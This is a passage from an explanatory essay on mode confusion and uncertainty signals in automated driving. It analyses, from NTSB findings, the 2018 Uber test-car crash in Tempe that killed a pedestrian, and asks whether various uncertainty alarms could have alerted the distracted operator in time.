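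Ordinary driver-assistance systems can also confuse drivers. In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton used software to search the international standard for adaptive cruise control for mode changes that a driver could not easily predict. They found 116 violations of their rules for predictable behaviour, 62 of them potentially dangerous, though they did not observe any drivers. For instance, the standard does not specify whether a car that has stopped behind another should next keep its distance from the car ahead or return to a set speed. A driver who guesses wrong may not brake when she needs to.

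*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) lists mode confusion and complacency as separate problems. A driver with mode confusion misunderstands what the car is doing but may still be watching closely, while a complacent driver has stopped watching closely. A low uncertainty reading could lead to both, because a driver who wrongly believes the car is competent has less reason to look at the road.

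### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself at up to 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out what the software made of her after that:

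| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None predicted, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
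| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road, so her earlier positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane. But whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using those positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

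At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it recognised that it could no longer do so and that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such emergencies, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when this delay began.

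The software was designed to brake hard after the delay only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limit. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before the impact it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A tablet beside the operator showed the route and the car's movement. Neither NTSB report describes a display of the changing classifications or of uncertainty. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber used to put a second person in each car to monitor its path on a laptop and note unusual events, but a few months earlier it had given both jobs to one operator.

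The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the automation. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

There may also have been some mode confusion. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports that the operator believed an automatic braking system was active when Uber had disabled it. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. But the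 NTSB did not include a mistaken belief about the brakes in its probable cause, and looking at the phone is enough to explain why the operator looked up so late.

### What a signal could have told the operator

The operator had no uncertainty signal, so we have to infer from the NTSB's timings how early an alarm would have had to sound for her to stop in time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted her that its automated driving was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. At 44 mph, the car needed about 70 feet to stop with the hardest braking the police thought possible there. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds. If she again needed three seconds to respond, the alarm would have had to sound at least 4.1 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's calculation allows more time for braking, which would raise the minimum to about five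 seconds.

An alarm based on total uncertainty could have sounded at every change of classification. The first change came 5.2 seconds before impact, early enough for the operator to stop by either calculation, and the second came at 4.2 seconds, early enough only by the less cautious one. If the alarm had sounded only at the third change, she would probably have been too late to stop, although she might have slowed down or swerved. But an alarm that sounds at the first change might also sound for many harmless objects, and after 73 automated trips around the same route she might have learned to ignore it.

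A signal of aleatoric uncertainty would probably have helped less. If it had risen with darkness, it would have been high for the whole trip and given her no particular reason to look up at that moment. If it had shown the changing classifications as sensor noise, it might have prompted her to slow down when she needed to brake hard or steer away.

Some evidence suggests that the uncertainty was mainly epistemic. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) says that the car had no adequate way to handle uncertainty from inaccurate sensor data, but the car reported no sensor failures. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through improved software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Better software could therefore remove much of the uncertainty without better sensors.

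An epistemic signal might still have missed part of the danger. It could have triggered early if several models had disagreed about whether the woman was a vehicle or a bicycle. But if every model had assumed that vehicles and bicycles stay in their lane, they would all have predicted the same wrong path. In Gansch and Adee's terms, the uncertainty about jaywalking was ontological, because the software's model left out something that mattered. Uber knew about jaywalkers and trained its operators to watch for them. After the crash, it added a rule that made the software allow for people crossing anywhere, which did not require an uncertainty estimate.

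Separate signals for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could have shown the operator that the object was unfamiliar and that she should take over, but only if the software had labelled the uncertainty correctly within about the first second and a half. The form of the alert would have mattered at least as much. She was looking at her phone, so she would probably have missed any gauge on the tablet, whichever kind of uncertainty it showed. Only something like a sound or a vibration could have made her look up.
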